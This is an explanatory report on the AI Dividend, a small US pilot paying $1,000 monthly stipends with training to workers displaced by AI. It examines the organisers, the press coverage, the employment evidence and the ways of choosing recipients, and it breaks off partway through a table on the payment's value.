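# The AI Dividend: a guaranteed-income pilot for US workers displaced by AI

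## What the AI Dividend is and who runs it

The AI Dividend is a small, privately funded programme in the United States that provides $1,000 a month and training to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to artificial intelligence. The first payments went out in late March 2026. The organisers planned to start with 25 to 50 people and had $300,000 available. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, reported the launch that week in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine* and described it as the first basic income programme for such workers.

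Almost all published coverage of the launch relies on Merchant's reporting. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* credits the newsletter in its first sentence, and Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month* takes its quotations from Merchant's interviews. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international network of basic income researchers and advocates, reprinted the newsletter's opening paragraph. Their agreement on the basic terms therefore rests on a single source, though a good one, since Merchant spoke to the people in charge. The exact launch date is less well supported. AICV's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a brief for readers in California's Coachella Valley, gives it as 25 March 2026, but the brief was published the same day, so that may be when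 the news broke rather than when anyone was paid.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Guaranteed Income an Unconditional Investment in Children and Families* (2025) counts more than 150 programmes launched in the United States since 2017 that give people regular cash. The AI Dividend is unusual in selecting people who have lost work because of AI, which is much harder to establish than where they live or what they earn. Earlier programmes with the same parent organisation selected people with low incomes, usually in one city.

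Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, asks how everyone else will share in the wealth if AI lets a few companies produce more with fewer workers. The word "dividend" suggests an answer, that the public holds a stake and should get a return on it. The pilot's organisers want AI companies to pay into it, but AICV wrote at the launch that no major AI company had publicly committed money. A separate government plan, proposed by the New York politician Alex Bores in April 2026, is also called an "AI dividend". It would provide direct payments to Americans and further money for workforce training and AI oversight, as Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported.

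### The organisations and the people

The Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI) and What We Will run the AI Dividend together. F4GI acts through the AI Commons Project, which is its subsidiary, according to Gizmodo. Press accounts are therefore consistent, though they name different organizations. Merchant named two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will. AICV named only F4GI, and Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (26 May 2026) named F4GI and What We Will. Applicants fill in a survey on the AI Commons Project's website, according to Moneywise.

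F4GI, the established partner, is a public charity that began in August 2020. Its profile on the donation site Propeller gives its aim as proving "a viable path to guaranteed income". Its first large programme was the Compton Pledge in California, announced as cash for about 800 low-income residents over two years (Jain Family Institute, *JFI, Mayor Aja Brown, and Fund for Guaranteed Income announce largest city-based*, 2020). By March 2023, F4GI was connecting about 2,000 low-income residents a month to cash, case management and community resources, according to its founder and then executive director, Nika Soon-Shiong. Soon-Shiong (2023) also described a newer programme, the Long Beach Pledge, which was to pay 250 single-parent families $500 a month for a year and offer services such as financial counselling. F4GI built the programme's payment platform in partnership with the city.

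The Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI) reports on its home page that it has disbursed $21 million to 6,000 beneficiaries in 48,262 transactions, or about $435 per transaction. AICV's figure, from March 2026, is over $25 million. The home page is undated, so the two figures may differ only because one is older. The AI Dividend is tiny by F4GI's standards. It pays fifty people $1,000 each a month, or $50,000 in total, and F4GI had forty times as many people on its monthly rolls in 2023. F4GI has a lot of experience distributing money and running services alongside the payments, but its published record shows no earlier case of choosing recipients by how AI affected their careers.

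What We Will is much younger. It calls itself a worker center, an American term for a group that helps workers with practical problems and organises them politically but is not a union. Its founders started it in response to the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026, as part of the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labour organisation with local chapters in the United States and Europe. What We Will describes itself as "a new organization, seeking funding", and says it is still developing its programmes and wants volunteers. It is a programme inside a nonprofit, although Merchant called it a nonprofit itself. Idealist's *Equity Tech Collective* lists it as "incubating" within Equity Tech Collective, which trains and mentors laid-off and underrepresented technology workers and helps other nonprofits with management.

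Nicholas Salazar, the executive director of F4GI, and Kaitlin Cort, the founder of What We Will, speak for the pilot. Before starting the pilot, Cort built AI applications for basic income pilots and government benefits at AidKit, a company that makes software for such programmes, according to her biography in Union of the Future Unemployed, a planning document she and her colleagues wrote in January 2026. She also taught at coding bootcamps, including Per Scholas and Hack Reactor. Before that, she trained as a labour organiser and co-founded Red Canary Song, a worker center for Chinese and Korean massage workers. Her teaching seems to have prompted the pilot. According to Moneywise, Cort told Merchant that the few jobs her students did find were often "demeaning" and involved checking bits of code that AI had written.

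Judging by the same planning document, the AI Dividend launched surprisingly quickly. The document was also an application to the Workers Lab Innovation Fund, which gives grants to projects of this kind, and it listed "AI Transition Basic Income pilots" among ideas for the next one to four years. Cort's team imagined the pilots as partnerships between government and foundations, attached to a reform of unemployment insurance, the state-run benefits that temporarily replace part of a laid-off worker's wages. For its own first year, the team planned a much smaller project, a mutual aid fund starting with $10,000. What We Will's *Join Our Mass Call* (2026) invited anyone who was unemployed or worried about layoffs in the tech sector to a call on 22 February with laid-off workers from Amazon and the *Washington Post*. The topics included campaigns for expanded unemployment insurance, retraining,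 portable benefits and a four-day week. The invitation didn't mention a cash programme of the group's own, but about a month later the AI Dividend was paying out money.

No public account explains why the schedule was accelerated. The most likely explanation is the partnership with F4GI, which already had charitable status, a payment system and years of practice. The January plan either treated these as work still to do or did not cover them. The partnership also changed the plan, which had called for a public partner. The AI Dividend has none, so the organisers could start without waiting for a legislature, but they have no public budget.

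The two partners want somewhat different things from it. F4GI exists to show that guaranteed income works. Cort's group holds that individual retraining is not enough and that workers need collective power. The January plan starts with practical help for people in crisis, then moves on to community, political education and legislative campaigns. Salazar gave Business Insider a third aim: "The goal is to help participants transition and find another job." One programme can pursue all three aims for a while, but they would not lead to the same verdict on a recipient who spent the year looking after a sick parent, or one who became an effective organiser but was still unemployed.

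### Guaranteed income, basic income and BIEN's objection

Reporters have called the AI Dividend a "basic income" and a "UBI program". The terms overlap in everyday use, but their differences matter here.

*Guaranteed income* is regular cash that a government or charity pays to a chosen group, usually for a limited time, to spend as they like. The University of Pennsylvania's *Guaranteed Income and Direct Cash Transfers* defines it as a regular payment to members of a community "with no strings attached and no work requirements". The funder can choose a narrow group, such as single parents in one district or former foster children. Mureithi, writing on BIEN's website, describes *universal basic income*, or UBI, as regular, unconditional cash for everyone, whatever their employment status or wealth. Stricter definitions add that UBI is permanent, is paid to individuals rather than households,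 and has no means test or work requirement.

*Unconditional* is the most confusing term. In this field it means that people accepted into a programme do not have to do anything, or spend the money in any particular way, to keep receiving it. A programme can reject nine in ten applicants and still pay the rest unconditionally. In a conditional cash transfer, by contrast, a family might lose its payment if the children stop attending school. *Cash plus* means cash combined with services such as training, mentoring or job referrals. It can be conditional or unconditional, since the services may be compulsory or optional.

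When BIEN reprinted the opening of Merchant's article, it added a notice above the text saying that "basic income" as used there did not meet BIEN's definition. BIEN gave no reason in the notice, but it was almost certainly objecting to how the pilot selects recipients. The AI Dividend pays cash regularly, but only to people chosen for what has happened to them in the labour market, while a basic income is supposed to go to everyone regardless of employment status. The time limit is a lesser problem. Mureithi's description requires regular payments but does not specify how long they last, and making the AI Dividend permanent for its 50 recipients would not turn it into a basic income.

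Salazar agrees with BIEN that the pilot is not a UBI. "UBI is universal, unconditional, and it's supposed to be permanent," he told Business Insider, whereas the AI Dividend is for a particular group for a limited period. Cort's team made a similar distinction in January, placing UBI five to ten years away in a long-term vision and transition pilots much sooner. The organisers describe the pilot as a guaranteed income with training attached, while the press has applied the UBI label too loosely.

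The Pennsylvania definition of guaranteed income requires that payments have no conditions, and so does the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's, which calls it an unconditional and recurring payment. If recipients of the AI Dividend had to attend the training to keep their money, the pilot would be a stipend for trainees, which is a much older idea, rather than a guaranteed income. Evidence from it would then be about a different policy. The two main accounts of the programme don't make clear whether attendance is required, and this is the most important gap in them.

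### The March and May accounts

Merchant wrote about the program in the week of the first payments. Business Insider published its report two months later, after interviewing Cort and Salazar, and its description of the terms differs from Merchant's on several points.

| | March 2026: Merchant | May 2026: Business Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | "up to $1,000" |
| Duration | a year | six to 12 months |
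| People paid | 25 to 50 | nearly 50 |
| Conditions | "no-strings" | "conditional" |
| Training | "combines cash with reskilling" | mentoring, projects and technical training |

The participant numbers don't conflict, since the organisers seem to have filled most of the places they had planned. Business Insider reported that the AI Dividend was working with hundreds of laid-off workers, about 270 of them from Oracle, but they cannot all be receiving the stipend if the paid cohort is under 50. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes how Oracle staff formed a Slack channel through Cort that spring. It grew to hundreds of members, and together they drafted a letter asking the company for better severance. Most of the 270 were probably part of that organising effort, not the cash programme.

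The AI Dividend also included training from the start. Salazar spoke of combining cash with reskilling in Merchant's March article, and Moneywise repeated the phrase. The "upskilling" mentioned in May was therefore not a later addition to the "no-strings payment" described in March.

The sharpest apparent contradiction in the table, between "no-strings" and "conditional", is mostly a matter of wording. Salazar called the programme conditional because it was "targeted right now for AI-displaced workers", which concerns who is eligible. "No-strings" concerns what recipients must do once they are enrolled, so the two descriptions can both be true. In the field's usual vocabulary, Salazar was describing the pilot as targeted, which has no bearing on whether it is unconditional. It may matter that "no-strings" was Merchant's own phrase in the article's opening, while "conditional" came from Salazar,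 who runs F4GI. But Salazar was contrasting the pilot with UBI, which is meant for everyone, and he did not say that recipients had to do anything to keep receiving payments.

The remaining question is whether the pilot places conditions on recipients' conduct. The best evidence comes from Dean Grey, a recipient who is an entry-level software engineer and former trucker, in a mid-May Business Insider piece. *I'm an early participant in a UBI program* (Grey, 2026) describes a stand-up every morning, a short meeting in which participants go over what they are building and what is blocking them. Grey also meets mentors every week and writes code alongside more experienced engineers. He is glad to take part and credits the stipend with giving him the time. He does not say that attendance is compulsory or that anyone has lost money by staying away. But one enthusiastic participant is weak evidence,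 because an attendance rule would never have affected him. A daily meeting can also become an obligation in practice without a written rule, particularly when the people running it are connected to the funders. Neither account covers whether a recipient who stopped attending in the second month would still be paid in the third, so the simplest test would be to ask the organisers.

Business Insider used the phrase "up to $1,000" in both of its May articles, but it also gave a flat "$1,000 monthly stipend" in the summary points at the top of each. "Up to" may reflect a change in the pilot's design, or just an editor's caution. If some recipients do get less, the reason matters. The organisers might be reducing payments so that people keep their other benefits, which would leave the money unconditional, or they might be paying in proportion to participation, which would make it conditional.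 There is no public evidence for either.

The duration is the detail most likely to have actually changed. Merchant reported a year, while Salazar said six to 12 months in a direct quotation. Money may explain the difference, since $300,000 covers 25 people at $1,000 a month for exactly 12 months, or 50 people for six, with nothing left for staff. If the cohort grew towards 50 before new donations arrived, the organizers would have had to shorten the term. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody involved has confirmed it. Payments may instead stop when a recipient finds work, which would fit Salazar's stated goal and also produce a range. That rule would matter more than a shorter term, because it would give recipients a financial reason to turn down a poor job, and the pilot would begin to resemble unemployment insurance.

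The Business Insider report of 26 May appears to be the most recent public account of the pilot as of early December 2026. It was published about two months into a programme that was to last between six months and a year. Bansal interviewed Cort for an article published on 17 June but did not mention the AI Dividend. What We Will has since been surveying tech workers with TechEquity about layoffs and AI, and the survey invitation does not mention the pilot either. For anyone first paid in late March, a six-month term would have ended with the August payment, and a full year would run until February 2027. Some of the first recipients may therefore have been without the stipend for three months, while others are still receiving it.

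## Deciding who was displaced by AI and choosing recipients

Workers apply to the AI Dividend through an online survey, and the organisers contact those who qualify, according to Moneywise. Merchant's March article adds that a team at the AI Commons Project assesses each applicant and selects people on a rolling basis. The organisers have disclosed little else about how they choose recipients, who can each receive up to $12,000.

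Cort told Merchant that the programme is "not only for tech workers" and listed call centre workers, copywriters, journalists, creative workers and data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. The first recipients were a narrower group. Many were low-income tech workers, aspiring software engineers who couldn't find work, or people who had lost tech jobs and been searching for more than a year. Cort said this was because AI had hit software engineering especially hard and many of her own students had pressing needs. Two months later, Business Insider described the programme as serving entry-level workers who struggle to find a job and tech workers who have lost one, and did not mention call centre workers or journalists.

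The organisers have not published the eligibility criteria, including any income ceiling, minimum period out of work, rule about residence or immigration status, or list of the evidence applicants must supply. It is also unclear how they treat applicants who have lost only part of their income, such as a designer whose earnings have halved, or whether rejected applicants can appeal.

Choosing recipients is easier for most guaranteed income programmes than for the AI Dividend. When Cook County in Illinois opened its programme in 2022, a single person had to earn less than $33,975 to qualify, and a family of four less than $69,375, as Fortune (2022) reported. About 36% of households were under the ceiling. Applicants could work out whether they qualified, and a tax return could settle most disputes. The AI Dividend's team has to judge whether AI caused an applicant to lose work, which the applicant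 often doesn't know.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

The pilot is meant for people who have lost jobs, opportunities or pay to AI, and these losses leave very different evidence behind.

A lost job is the best-documented kind of displacement. There is an employer, a date and usually a letter, but the employer's explanation may be untrue. "AI washing" means cutting staff for ordinary financial reasons and crediting AI because investors like to hear it. Gizmodo attributes the term to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The French Treasury also observes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), that AI is sometimes a cover for other reasons for redundancies. Some employers, by contrast, don't want their layoffs attributed to AI. Epic Games, a video game company, took care to deny that AI was behind its layoff of more than 1,000 people.

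Even an honest employer may have no single reason to give for a layoff. Union of the Future Unemployed, the planning document by Cort's team, lists several causes of the tech layoffs besides AI, including over-hiring in the pandemic, economic uncertainty and managers reasserting their leverage over staff. AI displaced a worker only if that person would still have the job without it. In a hypothetical company that cuts 100 programmers and would have cut 80 of them anyway, AI displaced the other 20, but the manager who drew up the list may not know which 20 they were.

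Lost opportunities are less well documented, because there may be no employer to ask. If a company decides not to advertise five junior jobs, the 400 graduates who would have applied never hear about them. Five would have been hired, but nobody can tell which five. Each of the 400 has lost a small chance of a job, a real loss that they could not easily report on an application form.

The cause of lost pay is particularly hard to establish for freelancers. A copywriter who used to get $400 for an article might now be offered $150 to tidy up a draft that a chatbot wrote, in which case AI is plainly the cause. But her income could also fall because her clients have smaller budgets or because writers who lost staff jobs are undercutting her. If AI eliminated those staff jobs, it has reduced her income even though none of her clients use it. Her invoices would show the fall in income but not the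 reason for it.

Dean Grey, the former trucker who described the pilot in *I'm an early participant in a UBI program*, shows how mixed one person's history can be. He paid for a coding bootcamp, then joined a company that trains people and places them with large clients. By the time he finished, hiring had slowed and, as he put it, companies were "obsessed with AI". He spent about five months on a waiting list before getting a fixed-term contract at Infosys, an IT services company. After it ended, he sent out hundreds of applications, which led to two video interviews. Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether to accept Grey, because AI helped to close the entry-level market just as he reached it, but no job he ever held went to AI. The pilot accepted him, so in practice it must count lost opportunities without requiring proof that a particular system took a particular job.

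### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence on AI and US jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

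The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in late 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, and there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the others. That shortfall of 21 out of 110 is the reported 19% gap, up from 15% a year earlier.

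Three of the study's findings matter for choosing recipients. First, the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people losing their jobs. Second, the gap appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the work themselves. Third, experienced workers show no comparable gap. In customer service, for example, employment of older workers has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

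Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. When the first version of the study came out, economists at Google blamed higher interest rates (Fortune, 2026). The Stanford team replies that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. But the team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms. The team calls its results descriptive and does not claim to have measured AI's effect.

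*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to test whether recent graduates' unemployment jumped in the summer of 2026. It found no jump, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. Differences in the data could partly explain why payroll records show damage and the survey doesn't. A computer science graduate who gives up on programming and works in a shop is missing from software payrolls, but the household survey counts her as employed. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect on a small group.

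Findings from abroad are also mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. DG Trésor also reports a slowdown in youth employment but concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect. French employers expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else is at least partly responsible.

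There is strong evidence that young people entering exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers, and fairly good evidence that AI is part of the reason. There is much less evidence that AI has displaced large numbers of experienced workers. This makes choosing recipients difficult, because the people with the best statistical case have the least paperwork. A 23-year-old who has never had a programming job belongs to the group with the clearest losses but has no layoff letter to show. A laid-off Oracle engineer with 20 years' experience has a letter and a severance agreement, but in the payroll data, experienced people in exposed occupations have done about as well as those in other occupations. Cort told Business Insider that many of the laid-off workers had spent years on old Java code and had not kept up with newer tools. Engineers can fall behind in this way whenever technology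 changes, whether or not AI is involved.

### Why averages cannot decide a claim

Suppose that AI caused the entire 19% gap. An assessor would still not know what to do with a particular applicant.

In the calculation above, 21 young people are missing from an occupation that would otherwise employ 110. Other people looking for work in it would have been unemployed anyway, because they had just moved city, interviewed badly or chosen a weak employer. If there were 14 of them (an invented figure), AI would be responsible for 21 of the 35 cases, or 60%. All 35 people could truthfully report the same occupation, the same dates and the same number of unanswered applications, so knowing the 60% share would not help an assessor identify the 21.

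Averages can also hide people with strong claims. A 50-year-old illustrator whose only client has switched to an image generator has a very strong claim, even though her age group shows no gap. The Stanford study covers full-time employees on company payrolls, so it would leave out both her and most of the freelancers Cort hopes to reach. Grey would also be hard to place, because the study sorts people by age rather than time in the occupation, and he is new to software after an earlier career.

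Averages still help the organisers decide where to look for applicants and how sceptical to be, but the organisers need evidence about each applicant to decide that person's case.

### Asking the worker

The simplest test is to ask applicants what happened. This takes minutes, costs almost nothing and, unlike the alternatives, can cover lost jobs, opportunities and pay alike. The pilot's survey presumably works this way, at least at the first stage.

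In the summer of 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 US workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3%, or fewer than 40 people, said yes, as SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) recounts. Slightly more said they weren't sure. About 9% said they had received a promotion or another advancement that they credited to AI. The question about lost jobs didn't cover people who were never hired or freelancers whose rates had fallen.

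Unlike Dixon's respondents, who had nothing to gain by saying yes, applicants to the AI Dividend stand to gain $12,000. Fraud is probably a smaller problem than honest mistakes. Someone who has heard nothing back from hundreds of employers can't find out why, and newspapers often blame AI, so many applicants will sincerely but wrongly believe that AI displaced them.

Asking "Did you lose work because of AI?" encourages applicants to say yes. Assessors learn more by asking which tasks the applicant used to do, who or what does them now, and how the applicant knows. A call centre worker might describe the month when a chatbot began answering billing questions and her team shrank from 30 people to 12. A translator could send invoices from before and after a client started asking for corrections to machine translations. Such details take effort to invent, and assessors can check some of them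 with former colleagues. But people who were never hired have few such details to offer.

### Asking the employer

An employer knows more than the worker about why it cut a job, but it also has more reasons to slant its explanation, which depends a good deal on the audience.

The best-known count of public explanations comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the job cuts that companies announce. US employers cited AI for 87,000 cuts in the first five months of 2026, according to The Meridian's *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026). The article's summary says AI eliminated 87,000 jobs, but the count can't support that because it records only the reasons employers gave. AI washing would inflate the count, which would also miss quiet restructuring and expired contracts.

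Workers attribute far more job losses to AI than employers do. The US has roughly 160 million people in work, and if 3% of them blame AI for a job lost since 2023, that is nearly five million people. Even if employers had cited AI at the 2026 pace for that whole period, the total would be about 750,000. The two measures differ in coverage, and a poll with 40 positive answers is imprecise, but a sixfold difference is too large to be sampling error. A programme that relied on workers' accounts would therefore be choosing from a much bigger pool than one that relied on employers' accounts.

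New York State now asks employers about the role of AI when they give legally required notice of a large layoff. OnLabor, a labour law blog, describes this as the first state action to require transparency about layoffs prompted by AI. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires many employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. New York's stricter version requires employers with at least 50 staff to give 90 days' notice when they lay off a third of their workforce or at least 250 people at one site.

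An employer who wants to impress investors can talk about AI on an earnings call but leave it out of the layoff notice, because admitting it there might attract regulators and anger staff. So a yes on the form is fairly good evidence that AI played a part, but a no is weak evidence that it didn't. Most of the people the pilot is meant to reach would never get a notice. A marketing agency with 40 employees can lay off three copywriters without filing one, and employers don't file notices for vacancies they decide not to advertise.

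WARN notices are more useful for finding people. What We Will says it watches the filings so it can contact workers before a layoff takes effect, so the organisers could meet applicants while they still have access to colleagues and records. However, relying on these notices favours employees of big companies, who are often the ones with severance pay.

### Using the occupation's exposure to AI

The organisers could avoid arguing about why each applicant lost their job by accepting anyone from an occupation that AI is likely to affect. They could choose the eligible occupations using exposure scores, which estimate how likely AI is to affect each one. Researchers combine these scores with employment records to study the labour market, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington.

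The Stanford study's main score comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They divided each occupation into tasks and rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score, called β, is the average over its tasks. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its β is 0.6.

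An exposure list is quick, predictable and hard to cheat, since an old payslip usually proves what someone did for a living. But β measures what AI could speed up, not whether an employer used it to cut jobs. If lawyers finish contracts in half the time, their firm might lay some of them off, or lower its prices and take on more clients. This is why the Stanford team also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where most of the use was requests to do the task. An exposure list based on β alone would admit many people whose occupations are growing.

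The list would also miss people who never got into a listed occupation. An aspiring software engineer who drives a truck would be recorded as a truck driver. The organisers could ask for a relevant qualification instead, but bootcamps have graduated people for years, and some of those graduates would not have found programming jobs in any job market.

### Official certification and the example of trade

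The United States has tried before to identify workers harmed by an economic change. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition after the government cut tariffs. OnLabor and Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation in Washington, both treat it as the natural precedent for helping workers displaced by AI.

The programme's first test of cause was so strict that the government approved no group of workers until 1969. Workers had to show that a tariff cut was the major reason for the increase in imports, and that the imports were the major reason for their layoff. Congress loosened the test in 1974, so that imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The law defined this as a cause that was important but not necessarily more important than any other. That wording would be a sensible starting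 point for AI, where job losses usually have several causes.

Under the programme, the government also examined why a workplace had shrunk rather than why one person had lost a job. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the US Department of Labor. Investigators then asked the employer for sales and production figures and often surveyed its customers to see whether they had switched to imports. If the department certified the group, the decision covered everyone who lost a job there for that reason within a set period, usually from a year before the petition until two years after the decision. Each worker then applied separately to a state agency for benefits such as extended income support and retraining.

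The investigators could compel employers to produce records, and one good investigation could settle hundreds of claims. But the process was slow. Congress gave the department 60 days to decide and later cut that to 40, but investigators missed the deadline when petitions surged. Laid-off workers had to wait for the decision and then deal with a second agency. Many people entitled to help never claimed it, some because they had never heard of the programme and others because they had already taken whatever job they could find.

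The definitions also lagged behind the economy. For years the programme covered only workers who made "articles", and the department turned down programmers whose jobs had moved abroad because it did not count software as an article. It changed its policy in 2006, after losing a series of court cases. Congress later let the programme's authorisation lapse, and in July 2022 the department stopped accepting new petitions and could not rule on those it already had. Workers who already qualified could keep their benefits.

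Certification would be harder for AI than it was for trade. Imports pass through customs and show up in customers' orders, whereas a company can adopt AI by paying for a software subscription. An investigator could still compare how many support calls people handled before and after a company introduced a chatbot, or a department's hiring plans from one year to the next. Companies keep such records, but a charity has no power to demand them. A petition must also name a workplace, which Grey and most of the young people in the 19% gap can't do.

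The pilot could still borrow the idea of deciding by group. If several laid-off Oracle employees from the same team applied, the assessors could establish once what had happened to the team, using the applicants' accounts and any documents they had kept, instead of judging each application separately.

### How often a reasonable test goes wrong

Any of these tests will pass some people it should reject and reject some it should pass. How much this matters depends on who applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 200 of them lost work to AI. Of those 200, 90% pass a survey question, but so do 40% of the other 800, because they sincerely blame AI or have guessed what the organisers want to hear.

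| Invented example | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work to AI | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Lost work for other reasons | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 people who pass, only 180 (36%) lost work to AI. If the organisers filled 50 places at random from those who passed, about 18 would go to AI-displaced workers and 32 to others. Nearly all AI-displaced applicants pass the question, but other applicants outnumber them four to one, so even a moderate error rate among the others makes them the majority of those who pass.

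The organisers could require stronger proof, such as a statement from the employer. Suppose that 30% of the 200 displaced workers could provide one, and 5% of the other 800 applicants. Then 60 displaced workers and 40 others would pass, and 60% of the places would go to displaced workers. But the test would turn away the other 140 displaced workers, and freelancers and new graduates would be the most likely to be excluded.

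The organisers might improve accuracy more by advertising the pilot where displaced workers are likely to see it than by making the form more demanding. If 60% of the 1,000 applicants had lost work to AI, the original easy question would pass 540 of them and 160 others, so 77% of those who passed would be displaced workers.

The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. Somebody who passes the test wrongly is usually still out of work and short of money, so the payment does some good, whereas somebody who fails wrongly gets nothing. The planning document makes a similar argument, warning that waiting for definitive proof would leave workers without payments "when they need them most". That is a good reason to prefer an easy test in an emergency, but it is less persuasive when there are only 50 places, because every place that goes to the wrong person is one that the right person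 doesn't get. An easy test would also weaken the organisers' case that AI companies should pay, since a company can reasonably object to compensating people whose jobs disappeared because of interest rates.

### Who hears about the programme

The organisers seem to have recruited people they had reason to believe. Grey says the AI Commons Project approached him. Cort had spent years mentoring people through coding bootcamps and nonprofit training programmes, according to Business Insider, and some of her former students couldn't find work. Grey had been through a bootcamp himself, though neither he nor Cort has said that this is how the organisers found him. What We Will had also built contacts through its calls for laid-off workers and the Oracle group.

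Recruiting this way suits a small programme because organisers who have watched someone search for a job for a year know more about that person's search than a survey could tell them. False applications are harder to make when organisers know applicants' histories. A larger share of applicants probably also meet the criteria, and raising that share helped most in the example above. According to the planning document, women and people of color who entered tech through bootcamps have suffered disproportionately from the layoffs and the collapse in hiring. A network of bootcamp graduates is a good way to reach them.

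But recruiting through a network misses people outside it. A call centre worker in rural Kentucky is unlikely to know anyone in the Tech Workers Coalition, and so may never hear Cort's statement that the programme welcomes call centre workers. This is probably the main reason the first recipients were mostly tech workers, despite the longer list of occupations. People who join an organising group may also be more confident and better connected than other unemployed people, so their results could make the programme look more effective than it is. And when organisers choose among people they know, outsiders may suspect favouritism even if there is none. To recruit copywriters and call centre workers, the organisers will have to go through those workers' unions, online forums and former employers, and perhaps reserve places for them.

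### Rolling selection, ranking by need, or a lottery

Even with a careful test, more people are likely to qualify than the pilot can pay. The pilot currently uses rolling selection, which is the fastest way to choose among them. Someone who is behind on the rent in April can get money in April, and the organisers can start before they have the staff to run a large application round. But rolling selection rewards people for hearing early, which again favours those close to the organisers. Someone who would have been an obvious choice in March may find no places left in June. Assessors can also unintentionally change the standard as places fill up. They can check each case closely for fraud, but a dishonest applicant who learns what kind of story succeeds can tell others.

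Ranking by need would put the money where it relieves the most hardship. Salazar told Business Insider that some participants were facing homelessness, and few people would object to paying them before an engineer living on severance. The January plan described something similar for its crisis service, which was to assess people's vulnerability by their immediate needs, role, length of service, visa status, severance, employer and location. But scoring need is difficult. Somebody has to decide whether a sick child counts for more than an expiring visa, then collect evidence on debts, savings and dependants from people who are already under strain. This is slow and intrusive, and it gives applicants a reason to exaggerate whatever is hardest to check. Ranking by need can also conflict with the pilot's aim of getting people into new jobs, since those in the deepest trouble may be the least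 able to spend every day on a coding project.

A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance. It leaves no room for favouritism, and rejected applicants can understand why they missed out. It can also give researchers a fair comparison group. But the organisers would have to wait for an application deadline, which would delay the first payments by some weeks, and a pure lottery would ignore obvious differences in need. Each false application would also be another ticket, so the organisers would need to stop people from entering twice. But they could draw the names first and verify only the winners, carefully checking 50 people instead of 1,000.

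A combination of published criteria, a monthly lottery and a few reserved places would probably work best for a programme this small. The organisers could publish a short list of criteria, including an income ceiling, and ask applicants for a specific account of what AI changed, with a payslip or invoices if they have them. Each month they could draw ten names from everyone who qualified and had not yet been chosen, and keep a few places outside the draw for people about to lose their homes. No applicant would wait more than a month for the next draw, and people who heard about the programme in the first week would have much less of an advantage. The pilot had nearly 50 participants by late May, so this change would have to wait for a second cohort and the funding for it.

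## Setting the payment and protecting recipients' other benefits

The AI Dividend pays $1,000 a month, apparently for six to 12 months. How much that helps depends on the recipient's rent, family and previous pay. It also depends on what other benefits the recipient gets, because some agencies reduce benefits when a charity starts sending someone money.

### What $1,000 a month amounts to

The federal poverty line for 2026 is $15,960 a year for one person and $21,640 for two, according to the Federal Register (2026). The stipend alone would put a single person at 75% of the line and a parent with one child at 55%.

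The table compares the stipend with other monthly amounts. The rent figure comes from the Census Bureau, and the pay figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for May 2024, when the median customer service representative earned $20.59 an hour. The bureau doesn't publish a separate figure for entry-level software developers, so the table uses the 10th-percentile pay for all software developers, about $79,850 a year.

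| | Monthly amount | $1,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty line, one person | $1,330 | 75% |
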